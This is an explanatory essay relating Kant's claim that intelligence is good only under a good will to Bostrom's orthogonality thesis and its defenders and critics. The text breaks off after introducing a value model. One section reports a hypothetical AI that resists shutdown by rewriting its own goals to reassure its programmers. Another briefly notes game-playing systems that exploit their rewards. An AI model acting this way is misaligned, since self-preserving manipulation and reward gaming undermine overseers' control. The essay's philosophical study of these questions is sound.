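# Is Intelligence Good in Itself? Kant's Conditional Goods and the Independence of Capability from Good Will

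## What did Kant mean by calling intelligence only conditionally good?

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) held that intelligence is a conditional good, meaning that it is good only when combined with what he called a good will. In a person who lacks a good will, he thought, a quick and penetrating mind can become bad. He makes this claim at the start of the first section of his *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), a short book in which he tries to find and establish the supreme principle of morality. The claim resembles Nick Bostrom's much newer orthogonality thesis in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (roughly, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal). How close the resemblance is depends on what Kant meant by a talent, a will and a condition.

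### The opening sentences

Kant begins from ordinary moral opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, he expected any normal, sane adult to accept, on reflection, the judgments he analyses. His opening therefore tells readers what he takes them to believe already, without proving it, and anyone who does not believe it will want more argument than these sentences contain.

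In his first sentence, Kant claims that nothing we can think of, in the world or outside it, is good "without limitation" except a good will (4:393, the volume and page in the standard German edition). He includes "outside it" deliberately. He had just argued in the preface that moral laws hold for all rational beings, not only humans, and he doesn't narrow that scope here.

Kant then turns to the talents of the mind. He names "understanding, wit, the power of judgment" and includes others like them, "whatever they might be called". He has no doubt that these talents are good in certain ways and worth wishing for. But they "can also become extremely evil and harmful" when the person using them lacks a good will.

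In that sentence, Kant treats intelligence as something it is reasonable to want. His phrase "can become" is a claim about what is possible, not a claim that clever people tend to be wicked. Grammatically, the talent itself becomes evil, though Kant could have written that it stays good while its owner does bad things with it. He also distinguishes what nature gives a person, including the talents, from the person's will, and he reserves the word "character" for the will.

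Kant says much the same about qualities of temperament, such as courage and persistence, and about gifts of fortune, such as power, wealth, honour, health and happiness.

On the next page, Kant argues that even moderation, self-control and sober reflection are only conditionally good. They seem to belong to a person's inner worth, and the ancients praised them unconditionally, but without the principles of a good will they can become extremely evil. His example is a villain whose cold-bloodedness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable than he would otherwise have been.

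### What a good will is

A person with a good will, in Kant's sense, makes decisions based on moral principles and treats moral considerations as conclusive reasons for acting. This is different from being warm-hearted or kindly. Kant also distinguishes a good will from a mere wish, because a good will requires effort, summoning "all the means" within the person's control.

Kant holds that a good will keeps its full worth even when its efforts fail. He imagines a person to whom a "stepmotherly nature" has given so little that even the greatest effort achieves nothing. This person's will, he writes, would still shine like a jewel, with its full worth in itself, and usefulness could add nothing to that worth. Such a poor natural endowment presumably includes little understanding or judgment. If so, talents depend on a good will to be good, but a good will doesn't depend on talents for its worth,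 even if it badly needs them to get anything done. Kant admits that there is something strange in this idea and that a reader may suspect it of resting on a "high-flown fantasy".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry finds two main ideas in Kant's claim that a good will is good without limitation. The first is that we can conceive of no circumstance in which we would think our own moral goodness worth giving up to get something else we want. Other good qualities can be worth giving up. It is better not to be witty, for example, if wit requires cruelty. The second idea is that a steadfast commitment to moral principles is the condition under which anything else is worth having. On this account, intelligence is worth having only if keeping it does not require a person to give up their fundamental moral convictions.

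That last formulation is a little weaker than what Kant wrote about the talents. A swindler who never had any moral convictions would satisfy it, because he gave none up for his intelligence. But he fails Kant's test, which is whether the will now using the intelligence is good. The entry also describes the value of other ends as entirely conditional on possessing and maintaining a good will, and this stronger version fits the opening of the *Groundwork* better.

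### Understanding, wit and the power of judgment

Kant's three talents are distinct abilities, which he explains in a later book on human nature, the *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). His explanations help settle how much of what we now call "intelligence" his claim covers.

Understanding is the ability to grasp rules and to think by means of concepts. Kant measures it by fit and not by quantity. A person can carry a great many concepts around and still miss the thing in front of them, while someone with a sound understanding has fewer concepts that match their objects. (Sometimes he uses the word more broadly, for the whole of our higher power of thought.)

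The power of judgment is the ability to tell whether a particular case falls under a rule. Zinkin (2025), in *Beautiful or Agreeable?*, gives the example of a talented doctor who can see which of two textbook diseases a patient has when a symptom could belong to either. Kant thought that people can exercise this talent but that nobody can teach it, because to teach is to pass on rules. A lesson in judgment would have to be a rule for telling when other rules apply, and the pupil would then need judgment to apply that rule, and so on without end. Kant says this is why judgment comes only with years.

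Kant sorts these abilities by the jobs that call for them. A servant with exact orders needs only understanding. An officer given a general rule needs judgment to work out what it requires in the situation at hand. A general needs reason to survey the possible situations and devise the rule. Reason is missing from the list of talents in the *Groundwork*.

Wit is the least familiar of the three, because the English word now usually means a gift for repartee. Kant's *Witz* includes joking, but it is a much wider ability to find likenesses among things that seem different. Zinkin quotes a definition of it as "the faculty of thinking up the universal for the particular". Someone uses wit when they notice that lightning behaves like the spark from a charged rod, and so arrive at one idea that covers both. Judgment, as the *Anthropology* defines it, works in the opposite direction, starting with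 a given rule and looking for its instances.

The boundary between wit and judgment shifted over Kant's career. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, he had classed the unteachable talent of judging as "mother wit", which Zinkin describes as a kind of intelligence, the knack of getting a case right without following a rule. By 1790, in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment*, he assigned the task of finding a universal for a given particular to what he calls reflecting judgment. Zinkin argues that this is the old talent of wit under a new name. *Wit, Hypothetical Use of Reason and Reflecting Power of Judgment*, a historical study that traces the concept back to Alexander Baumgarten's psychology, also treats wit as one of the main forerunners of the later theory. The exact boundary doesn't affect the *Groundwork* passage, since Kant considers both talents only conditionally good.

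Kant also thought that people are born with very unequal talents. Cohen, in *The anthropology of cognition and its pragmatic implications*, collects his descriptions: geniuses who open new paths, mechanical minds that advance slowly by experience, and superficial minds that know the titles of everything but not the contents. Kant thought clear minds were fairly common and acute judgment rarer. On Cohen's reading, he saw a purpose in this variety. People with different minds disagree, which pushes them to look for better evidence and so advances the knowledge of the species. Cohen also argues that, for Kant, we have enough control over our thinking to become better knowers. But the talents we start with are a matter of luck, which helps explain why Kant did not judge a person's worth by them.

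### How far this is "intelligence"

In writing about AI, "intelligence" usually means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. Much of that skill falls within Kant's three talents. A doctor who predicts the course of a fever uses general rules (understanding), recognises this patient as an instance of them (judgment), and in an unfamiliar case may notice a resemblance to another illness (wit). Any planner, human or machine, probably needs at least one of these talents.

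Kant's talents match the modern definition of intelligence only loosely in places. He defines them by what a person can grasp or tell apart, while the modern definition concerns what an agent can bring about. He had other words for that. Skill, in the *Anthropology*, is the ability to carry out any purpose one likes. Prudence is the ability to use other people for one's own purposes. Wisdom is the perfect practical use of reason in accordance with law, and he doubted that human beings could ever fully reach it. He guessed that people fully acquire skill at around twenty, prudence at around forty and wisdom at around sixty. Intelligence in the modern sense is close to skill and prudence combined, without wisdom.

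Kant's talents also include things that the modern definition leaves out. For him, judgment covers what is fitting and proper as well as what is feasible. In the preface to the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, he says that people need a power of judgment "sharpened through experience" to see where moral laws apply. Even understanding concerns more than means. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Kant pairs each higher faculty with a question, and the one for understanding is "What do I want?"

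Kant also did not count every sort of scheming as intelligence. He wrote that a head for intrigue is often mistaken for great but misused understanding, when it is really how very limited people think; one can cheat a trusting person only once, and after that the trick works against the trickster. This remark is about low cunning, so it is consistent with the capable and self-possessed villain of the *Groundwork*, whom Kant plainly thought possible.

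Most importantly, reason is not on the list. Kant agreed with his predecessors that a rational agent must choose suitable means to its ends, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, he also held that conforming to the moral law is essential to rational agency. If "intelligence" meant reason in that full sense, it would be strange for Kant to call it only conditionally good. The narrower modern sense avoids this problem, because skill at prediction and planning is a talent of the mind by any ordinary standard, and Kant's phrase "whatever they might be called" is broad enough to include it.

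### Why "conditional" does not mean "merely useful"

For Kant, something can be only conditionally good without being good only as a tool. The two ideas are easy to confuse because we habitually divide all goods into those with intrinsic value and those with instrumental value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that this habit treats two separate distinctions as one, and that Kant is one of the philosophers who kept them separate.

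One distinction concerns where a thing's value comes from. Intrinsic value is value a thing has in itself, and extrinsic value comes from some other source. The other distinction concerns how we value things. We value something finally, or as an end, when we value it for its own sake, and instrumentally when we value it as a means to something else. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental". In the 1996 reprint of the essay, Korsgaard says she is writing about the goodness that makes a thing worthy of choice, as opposed to the moral worth of characters and actions. That sort of goodness is the relevant one here because the question is whether intelligence is worth having.

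A thing can be valuable for its own sake and still owe its value to something outside it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *A Distinction in Value: Intrinsic and For Its Own Sake* (1999), make the general claim that some final values are not intrinsic. A stock example is a dress that people treasure because Princess Diana owned it. They do not want it as a means to anything, but they would not treasure an identical dress she had never owned. Kant's best example is happiness, which everybody wants for its own sake, though he says its goodness depends on a good will.

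Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) accepts the separation but corrects some of the details. Langton points out that penicillin was useful for millennia before anyone knew it, so usefulness is a way of having value and not just a way of being valued. And a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage without treating the ring as a tool. She therefore classes instrumental value as one kind of extrinsic value, the kind a thing has because of its effects. Many other things also get their value from something else without being merely useful.

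A forger may have an eye for detail good enough to match the brushwork and cracked varnish of a seventeenth-century landscape. A museum conservator uses an equally good eye to repair paintings and expose fakes.

The eye has instrumental value for both the conservator and the forger, and if anything more for the forger, who earns more from it. Both may also value it finally, since either might spend a free afternoon studying the veins of a leaf just for the pleasure of seeing it exactly. Kant denies that the eye has intrinsic value, which would make it equally good in both heads, because considered by itself it is the same eye. He thinks its value is extrinsic and depends on the will that directs it. The conservator's eye is therefore good, and the forger's is not, however much he enjoys it and however well it serves him.

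Being conditionally good, in Kant's sense, is different from being useful. The forger's eye is extremely useful to him, but it fails Kant's condition. If the conservator's hands began to shake and she had to retire, her eye would serve no purpose, but Kant's condition would still allow it to be good, and worth having for its own sake, in a person like her. A critic can reply that the eye stays good in the forger too and that only the forger is bad. Kant asserts the contrary in these opening sentences without arguing for it.

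It is still unclear exactly how a conditional good depends on a good will. Langton distinguishes three possible answers for happiness. Happiness might help a good will do its work, a good will might make a person deserve happiness, or happiness might be good because a good will chooses it. She thinks Kant's main reason was desert, and she reads Korsgaard as favouring choice.

Desert does not explain well why talents such as intelligence are only conditionally good, since nobody earns a quick understanding before receiving it, and Kant calls talents gifts of nature. The idea that talents are good because they help the good will fits better, but it would turn intelligence back into a mere tool of that will. Kant's wording in the *Groundwork*, where he speaks of the will "that is to make use of" these gifts, suggests that the condition concerns their use. On that reading, intelligence is good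 when a good will governs what it is used for. Arguments about why happiness is a conditional good therefore need adjustment before they apply to intelligence.

Langton also doubts that Kant's "unconditioned" means exactly the same as "intrinsic", although Korsgaard treats the two as equivalent. Suppose that human beings confer value on themselves. Their value then depends on a condition, the conferring, but comes from nothing outside them, so it is both conditioned and intrinsic. This is a real puzzle about the worth of persons, but it does not arise for the talents, because the will that supplies their condition is distinct from them.

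### "Evil" and "harmful"

Kant says that a talent without a good will can become "extremely evil and harmful". Harm concerns what happens to people, while evil, for Kant, concerns the will and the principles it acts on. He makes the same distinction when he says that a villain's coolness makes him "far more dangerous" and "also immediately more abominable in our eyes". To judge how dangerous the villain is, we have to think about what he is likely to cause, but we can find him abominable immediately, before he has hurt anybody.

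Either failure can occur without the other. If the forger spends ten years making flawless fakes and no dealer ever buys one, nobody loses any money, but on Kant's view his talent has still become bad. Kant makes a similar point about good fortune when he says that an impartial spectator could take no satisfaction in the unbroken prosperity of someone with no trace of a good will. The spectator would object even if that person had harmed no one.

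Harm without evil is just as easy to find. The conservator, working with complete integrity, mistakes a layer of glaze for later varnish and ruins the painting by stripping it off. Her skill made the damage possible, since a clumsier restorer would never have had access to the picture. On Kant's account her will loses none of its worth, because its worth does not depend on results. A good will, which is Kant's condition, is therefore enough to keep a talent from becoming evil, but keeping it from doing damage also takes knowledge, sound judgment and some luck.

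## What does it mean to say that intelligence and goals vary independently?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, like Kant's claim that a talent of the mind can become evil, is about what is possible, though Bostrom was thinking of artificial minds. People who argue that advanced AI could be dangerous often use the thesis as a premise.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) pictures intelligence and final goals as the two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes of a graph. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and each point on the graph represents a possible agent. Bostrom's thesis is that agents can "freely vary" along both axes, so an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have "more or less any final goal".

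Bostrom uses "intelligence" in its usual modern sense of skill at prediction and planning. He thinks an agent could have an enormous amount of this skill and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to fill the universe with paperclips.

The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions, and Bostrom gives some. A very simple system probably can't have very complicated goals, because storing goals takes memory and connecting them to the system's decision-making takes processing power. A thermostat, for example, couldn't store the goal of creating a just society. Another exception is that an intelligent mind that can alter itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception rules out the combination that worries people, which is high intelligence with a simple and harmful goal.

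### Why planning can serve any goal

Bostrom begins by warning against generalising from human beings. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, however different they seem to us. He expects that an evolved alien would want things like food and safety, and that a social one might resent free-riders. An artificial mind need not care about any of these things. The comparison does more to weaken the intuition that intelligent minds must have goals like ours than to prove that intelligence and goals vary independently, because some combinations of the two could still be impossible even if the range of possible minds is vast.

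His main positive reason is that an agent can search for good plans for any goal. Software that finds the fastest route to a hospital will also find the fastest route to a bank the driver plans to rob.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a recent version of this argument in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine somebody who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed their family. This person will work out how to make cubes efficiently, and won't give up just because cubes are boring. They then imagine connecting the same calculations directly to a mind's actions, so that it does whatever leads to the most cubes. The calculations don't have to change, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mind could pursue cubes for their own sake about as competently as the person who sells them.

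It is fair to ask whether the paid worker's skill really comes away so cleanly. Human beings are good at solving problems partly because they are curious, and a mind that cared only about cubes might never bother to learn chemistry. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, a wiki entry he edits with others, answers a version of this worry about paperclips. If research leads to more paperclips, a sufficiently intelligent paperclip-maker will see that and do the research. Anyone who can point out that it would do better by being curious has found a better plan for making paperclips, and the machine could find that plan too. (Bostrom makes a related claim, that agents with very different final goals would tend to want some of the same means.)

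Current methods of training AI give some practical support for this independence. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximise a numerical reward that its developers specify. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, observes that developers can train a system to become excellent at maximising more or less any reward, including a silly one. Some systems trained on video games have found ways to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. However, a system can't learn much from a reward it almost never receives. Dung also leaves open whether such a wide range of rewards could be used to train the very broad abilities of a superintelligence, meaning an AI vastly superior to humans intellectually.

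### Hume on belief and desire

One objection is that a highly intelligent agent would learn what is right, and that learning it would make the agent want to do it. The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act without some desire, which would answer this objection.

In the *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume argues that a passion can be unreasonable in only two ways. It may rest on a false belief that something exists, as when a child fears a ghost, or the person acting on it may choose means that won't achieve the end. If neither mistake is present, reason can't condemn the passion, however strange it is. Even someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, Hume says, is not going against reason.

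According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Hume's view of motivation is perhaps still dominant. One argument for it is that if beliefs were enough to motivate, people with the same beliefs should have the same motives. But some prominent philosophers reject Hume's view, including Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon. They think that believing it right to keep a promise can by itself move a person, at least a little, to keep it. On such views, someone who is not moved has suffered some kind of cognitive failure. That would be awkward for Bostrom, because one would expect a superintelligence to avoid such failures.

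He therefore tries not to depend on Hume, and describes three ways his thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. Suppose the sand-counting machine has to close a beach where local people fish, and closing it would wrong them.

The machine might believe that closing the beach is wrong, and the belief might even give it some motive to stop, but its desire to count could be stronger. Or it might never form that belief, because it could predict the tides, the price of fish and the exact words of the protest without making any moral judgment of its own. Or it might be built so differently from people that nothing inside it works like human beliefs and desires, in which case a theory about what human beliefs can do would not apply to it.

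The reply that appeals to a stronger desire has to concede that, if moral beliefs always motivate a little, a machine that holds them can't have counting sand as literally its only motive, though it might behave exactly as if it did. The other two replies avoid this concession, but each relies on a further claim about what a highly intelligent system could lack. Together, the three replies show that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute Bostrom. A critic would also have to show that great intelligence brings moral beliefs with it and that the motivation from those beliefs outweighs the system's other desires.

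### Future Tuesdays

Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, not rationality, and he explains the difference with an example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines a man who cares equally about the quality of all his future experiences, except those on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he minds pain as much as anybody. But he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday, so he would always choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other future day. He has no theory about Tuesdays that would explain this preference.

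If this man needs an operation, he may call every clinic in the city to find a surgeon who works on Tuesdays, and turn down a Wednesday appointment with a better anaesthetic. Parfit thinks his preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man may lack some sensitivity to what Bostrom calls "objective reason" and still be superb at getting what he wants.

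Some philosophers deny that the man is irrational. Sharon Street wrote a defence of him, to which the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies. She observed that if his preferences switch at midnight, his Monday self is in effect at war with his Tuesday self and schemes to make it suffer. His week as a whole might then go badly, since the Tuesday self will try to cancel the operation. But this is a conflict between goals, and each self could still plan as well as anyone.

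Bostrom applies the same reasoning to morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and any fully rational agent who grasped them would act on them, an agent might be brilliant at planning but lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. Kant's list of talents similarly left out reason.

Bostrom chose the narrower concept because he wanted to know what powerful systems would do, and a system can greatly influence the world without being rational in Parfit's sense. Some critics answer that real intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them. Critics who define intelligence this way are no longer denying what Bostrom said, and they still have to show that planning skill could not become dangerous without this further ability.

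### Armstrong's defence

Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, argues for the thesis in more detail in *General Purpose Intelligence*. He first admits that it is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the intelligence of the agent that has them. An agent might want to be much less efficient, for example, or to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Armstrong sets these goals aside, along with goals so complicated that they would cripple any agent, for instance because it would need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was.

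The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. Defending this claim for highly intelligent agents is enough, because an agent can easily be made less intelligent.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical design for an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. In theory, no other agent does much better, but no computer could run it. Armstrong asks us to imagine a similar agent, with unlimited resources, trying to design an ordinary AI that would pursue the same goal in our world. If it succeeded, Armstrong argues, such an AI could exist even though its designer could not. A doubter may reply that whether the designer would succeed is the point in dispute.

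Armstrong then spells out what the doubter has to believe. If no highly intelligent agent could have some goal G, then a human society that badly wanted to build an intelligent agent with that goal would fail, even with a million years and huge resources. No training or evolutionary pressure could produce such an agent. A well-resourced society could not even achieve G by working towards it directly, which he thinks contradicts everything we know about human nature.

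He also argues from what he calls an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If we had one, we could connect it to a much less intelligent machine with goal G. The machine would query the Oracle about the results of each option and pick the option that best served G. Together they would be a superintelligence with that goal, so anyone who denies the thesis must hold that nobody could build an Oracle. This argument is stronger than the one from AIXI, because any superintelligence must already be able to predict the results of its actions. Anyone who doubts the thesis has to explain why that ability would vanish if it served a different goal.

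Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for the superintelligent machines that people might build. They might all end up with one of a small set of goals (convergence), or there might be large categories of goals that none of them could have (incompleteness). He thinks convergence is very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if designers foresaw it and did everything they could to prevent it. He concedes that his case against incompleteness is weaker, although incompleteness would be enough to make the thesis false. He claims to have made the thesis more likely for machines that people could build, but not to have proved it.

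### Agents with a reason to change their goals

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe a different kind of exception. They imagine a machine that cares only about paperclips and is not yet very powerful. Its programmers become frightened and consider switching it off. The machine could promise to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep its promise once it was strong. So it rewrites its own goals to give the programmers' wishes as much weight as paperclips. It does this for the sake of paperclips, because it could not make any if it were switched off.

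A change like this normally makes sense only if other agents can affect how well the machine does and can at least partly see what its goals are. The machine must also expect the change to serve its old goals better than keeping them would. Whether it works this out depends on how intelligent it is, so its goals come to depend on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues think that nearly all such machines might end up with almost the same goals where many of them are competing to survive.

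They present this as a counterexample only to a strong version of the thesis. In their terms, strong orthogonality means that almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. Weak orthogonality means that almost any such pair is compatible in *some* environment. The story does not count against the weak version, because a machine far more powerful than everything around it would not need to reassure anyone.

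Miller and colleagues count a mind that wants to be stupid, an example they credit to Bostrom, as an exception to both the weak and strong versions of the thesis. Changing the environment doesn't help when the goal itself is to lose one's intelligence. For more examples of such self-referential contradictions, they cite Häggström's *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). But such goals are rare and odd, and Bostrom's "more or less" already allows for them.

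"Strong" has another meaning in Yudkowsky's wiki entry. The weak form is that, for any achievable goal, some possible agent has that goal. The strong form is that such an agent needs no special twist or defect, so pursuing the goal is no harder for it than for someone paid to do so. If a paperclip-maker had to be somewhat unintelligent to miss that paperclips are pointless, the strong form would be false, but the weak form could still be true.

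### Three claims that people run together

Most of these disputes are easier to follow if we separate three claims. *Possible combination* means that a mind with high intelligence and bad goals could exist. *Statistical independence* means that, among the minds that actually exist, knowing how intelligent one is doesn't help you predict how good its goals are. *Causal independence* means that we can raise a mind's intelligence without changing its goals, and change its goals without changing its intelligence.

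Suppose that 100 of 500 less intelligent AI systems have bad goals, but only 5 of 500 highly intelligent ones do. High intelligence can then be combined with bad goals, because five systems have both. But intelligence and goals are not statistically independent in this group. A system picked at random from all 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals, and if we learn that it is highly intelligent, we should lower that to 1 per cent.

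We can't tell from the numbers alone whether causal independence holds. The richest companies may build the most intelligent systems and also spend the most on making them safe. Intelligence and good goals would then go together, even if making any one system more intelligent left its goals unchanged. Or a system that understands people better may come to care about them more, in which case causal independence is false.

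Bostrom claims that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any goal. He says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, and several of his other remarks conflict with the idea that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. He expects evolved creatures to share certain motives, and he thinks that a computer copy of a human brain might inherit human motives. He also says that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values.

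His wording has misled people all the same. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) quotes his later book *Superintelligence*, where he calls intelligence and final goals "independent variables", which a statistician would naturally take to mean uncorrelated. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes "orthogonal" for inviting the same reading and reports a poll of readers on what the thesis implies. In that poll, 14 out of 16 chose the answer that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a reworded poll, 10 out of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post's author admits that the first question was ambiguous, but the results suggest that the name causes confusion.

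Critics can be misled as well as supporters. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic because they assume an "absolute separation" between intelligence and values. The paper argues that what a living thing learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence involves values from the start. That may well be true, and it gives good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals are unrelated in animals, but it doesn't show that nobody could build a mind in which the two were separate.

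Causal independence is the hardest of the three to assess. Armstrong declines to defend it, saying it could be quite hard even to define what it would mean for intelligence and goals to vary freely over time. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes being able to design a system for any goal from being able to swap a system's goals while it is running. The swap is easy if the system has separate parts for modelling the world, making plans and scoring the results. It may be harder if the system has learned to do all of these together.

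The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, but doubts that a mind would keep such a goal as it grew. A system that learns physics, rewrites itself and competes with rivals has to keep working out what "paperclip" means as its understanding of the world changes, and rivals without that task may beat it. The essay predicts that goals will drift towards intelligence itself, not towards kindness. Its evidence is mostly an analogy with people, whose primitive urge to explore the next valley eventually led to space telescopes and particle colliders. The analogy is suggestive, and the essay also lists results that would count against its prediction, such as increasingly capable models holding on to the exact targets of their training. If the essay is right, causal independence is false, but Bostrom's thesis survives because a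 brilliant paperclip-maker is still possible.

Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes an agent that revises its goals as following a path through the space of possible goals. If orthogonality holds, most goals are possible endpoints for such paths. If every superintelligence would discover the one true morality and adopt it, there is only one endpoint. The number could also lie somewhere in between, and then the agent's starting point would matter a great deal. Orthogonality in this sense requires more than the possibility of combining a goal with high intelligence, because a goal that a mind holds briefly and then abandons would not count.

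### How likely bad goals are, and how hard good ones are to instil

The thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently doesn't imply anything about how often highly intelligent minds will have bad goals. Dung points out that a superintelligence could be "very likely, although not necessarily" moral without contradicting it. The number of possible goals doesn't give us a probability either, because developers don't pick goals at random, and how well they instill the goals they intend depends on their methods. This is a problem for people who argue that a machine is unlikely to have a goal compatible with human survival because very few possible goals are.

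The thesis also does not settle how easy it is to give a machine good goals. Bostrom says it does not imply that this would be easy, even for people who already knew how to build an intelligent machine. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any given method of making AI will instil some preferences more easily than others. They believe that current training methods favour strange and unintended preferences, but they argue for that claim separately and say it has nothing to do with orthogonality.

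Even such a weak claim matters in practice, although *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* concludes that it has almost no practical relevance. Armstrong cites several writers who have argued that any sufficiently intelligent being would behave morally. If they were right, nobody would need to check a superintelligent machine's goals before switching it on. He thinks designers should take the thesis mainly as a warning against relying on intelligence to make a machine moral. Yudkowsky adds that the thesis is equally a reason to think a machine with good goals is possible, since a highly intelligent agent could have those goals too.

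## Does the possibility of misuse show that intelligence is only conditionally good?

Bostrom's thesis that a brilliant mind could pursue a terrible goal does not establish Kant's claim that intelligence is good only when a good will directs it. The thesis is about which minds are possible, while the claim is about what intelligence is worth, so a person can consistently accept either one and reject the other.

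Someone who accepts Bostrom's thesis can still believe that intelligence is good wherever it occurs. If a machine turned a city into paperclips, they could say that its ingenuity was good but that the loss of the city mattered far more. Kant's argument also doesn't depend on Bostrom's thesis, because it requires only that some intelligent people be bad, which is a much weaker claim. If every mind above some very high level of intelligence had to be good, Bostrom's thesis would be false, but there could still be clever swindlers below that level, and Kant could still make his 1785 argument about them.

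### The argument written out

Getting from misuse to conditional value takes a premise about value as well as one about possibility. Kant doesn't set out his opening as a formal argument, but a fair reconstruction is:

1. Intelligence can coexist with a will that is not good.
2. When it does, it is not good.
3. So the goodness of intelligence depends on the will.

Premise 1 requires only possible combination, the weakest of the three kinds of separability. It therefore doesn't depend on how rare intelligent villains are, or on whether people tend to become kinder as they become cleverer.

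Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, suggests that a person who carries out a complex plan to hurt many people exercises rationality as much as if the plan had helped them. One could resist this by defining rationality to include knowing and pursuing what is good. Hurka answers that this definition assumes there are goods independent of rationality, so nobody who uses it can explain all goodness in terms of rationality. In any case, if intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, premise 1 is very hard to deny.

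Premise 2 is more controversial. It can be true even if intelligence benefits the villain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) makes the same point about health: if John is a villain, his health may be good for him, yet we may think it bad that he is healthy.

It also matters how many villains premise 2 covers. If intelligence fails to be good in even one of them, it isn't good in every circumstance and so isn't an unconditional good. But the argument shows that its goodness depends on a good will in particular only if premise 2 is true of everyone who lacks one. By Kant's standard, that is a lot of people. A surgeon who saves lives only to become famous lacks a good will, but most of us would hesitate to say that nothing about her skill is good.

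Even if premise 2 is true of everyone without a good will, the argument shows only that a good will is necessary for intelligence to be good, not that a good will is enough.

### What supports the second premise?

The most obvious support for Kant's view is our reaction to cases like his cold-blooded villain. The villain's coolness makes him more dangerous, but this shows only that coolness has bad effects. It also makes him more abominable, which is closer to what Kant needs, but a critic can say, as with the forger, that only the man is bad.

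Korsgaard (1986), in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, finds a more general argument in Kant. We justify a means by pointing to its end. If that end is only conditionally good, we have to justify it too, and the justification would never finish unless it reached something unconditionally good. For Kant, this is the good will, and the justification of everything else must lead back to it. On this argument, intelligence is good only when a good will directs it.

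Korsgaard also distinguishes two ways of deciding whether something is good. On the first, a pleasant or desirable thing counts as good unless there is an outside reason against it, such as the pain it causes other people. On the second, which she attributes to Kant, a thing that is only conditionally good needs a sufficient reason in its favour, and doing no harm isn't enough. The second test would support premise 2 even for a villain who never hurts anyone. But it applies only to conditionally good things, and the dispute is about whether intelligence is one of them. Someone who thinks intelligence is good in itself can agree that justification has to stop somewhere and say that it may stop at intelligence.

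The need for a stopping place does not determine what it is. Korsgaard thinks Aristotle reasoned in much the same way and arrived at contemplation, by which he meant the activity of understanding rather than research. In his view, much moral and political work is worth doing only because something is wrong. A doctor's work, for example, depends on illness, and if doctors cured everyone permanently, people would still need something to live for. He therefore gave an intellectual activity the place that Kant gives to the good will.

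Kant needs a further argument to rule this out. As Korsgaard reconstructs it, most things we want are good because we want them. But a want can be bad, so wanting something can't be enough to make it good. We regard our ends as good when we choose them with full rational autonomy, so this autonomy must be the source of their value.

Langton doubts several steps of this argument. She points out that I could regard my ends as good without thinking that I have any power to make them good. She also observes that the source of a good thing is often not good itself, since war can produce good poets and chicken manure can produce good roses, though she admits that this objection may be too hasty. If these doubts are justified, premise 2 has to rest mostly on our judgments about particular cases, such as the villain and the forger.

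### A simple model

A little arithmetic makes it easier to see what misuse can and can't prove. Let *c* be an agent's capability, which is zero or more. Let *w* be the direction of its will, from −1 for an agent bent entirely on harm to 1 for an agent bent entirely on doing good. The value of the result is then

*V* = *c* × *w*.

Capability multiplies the will, so it increases both the good that a well-meaning agent does and the harm that a malicious one does. Raising capability *c* from 10 to 20 raises *V* from 5 to 10 if *w* is 0.5, but lowers *V* from −5 to −10 if *w* is −0.5.

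This version of the model builds in the assumption that intelligence has no value apart from the will. To drop the assumption, let *b* be the value that each unit of capability has in itself, whoever has it:

*V* = (*c* × *w*) + (*b* × *c*).

The last column of the table shows what happens if *b* is 0.2.

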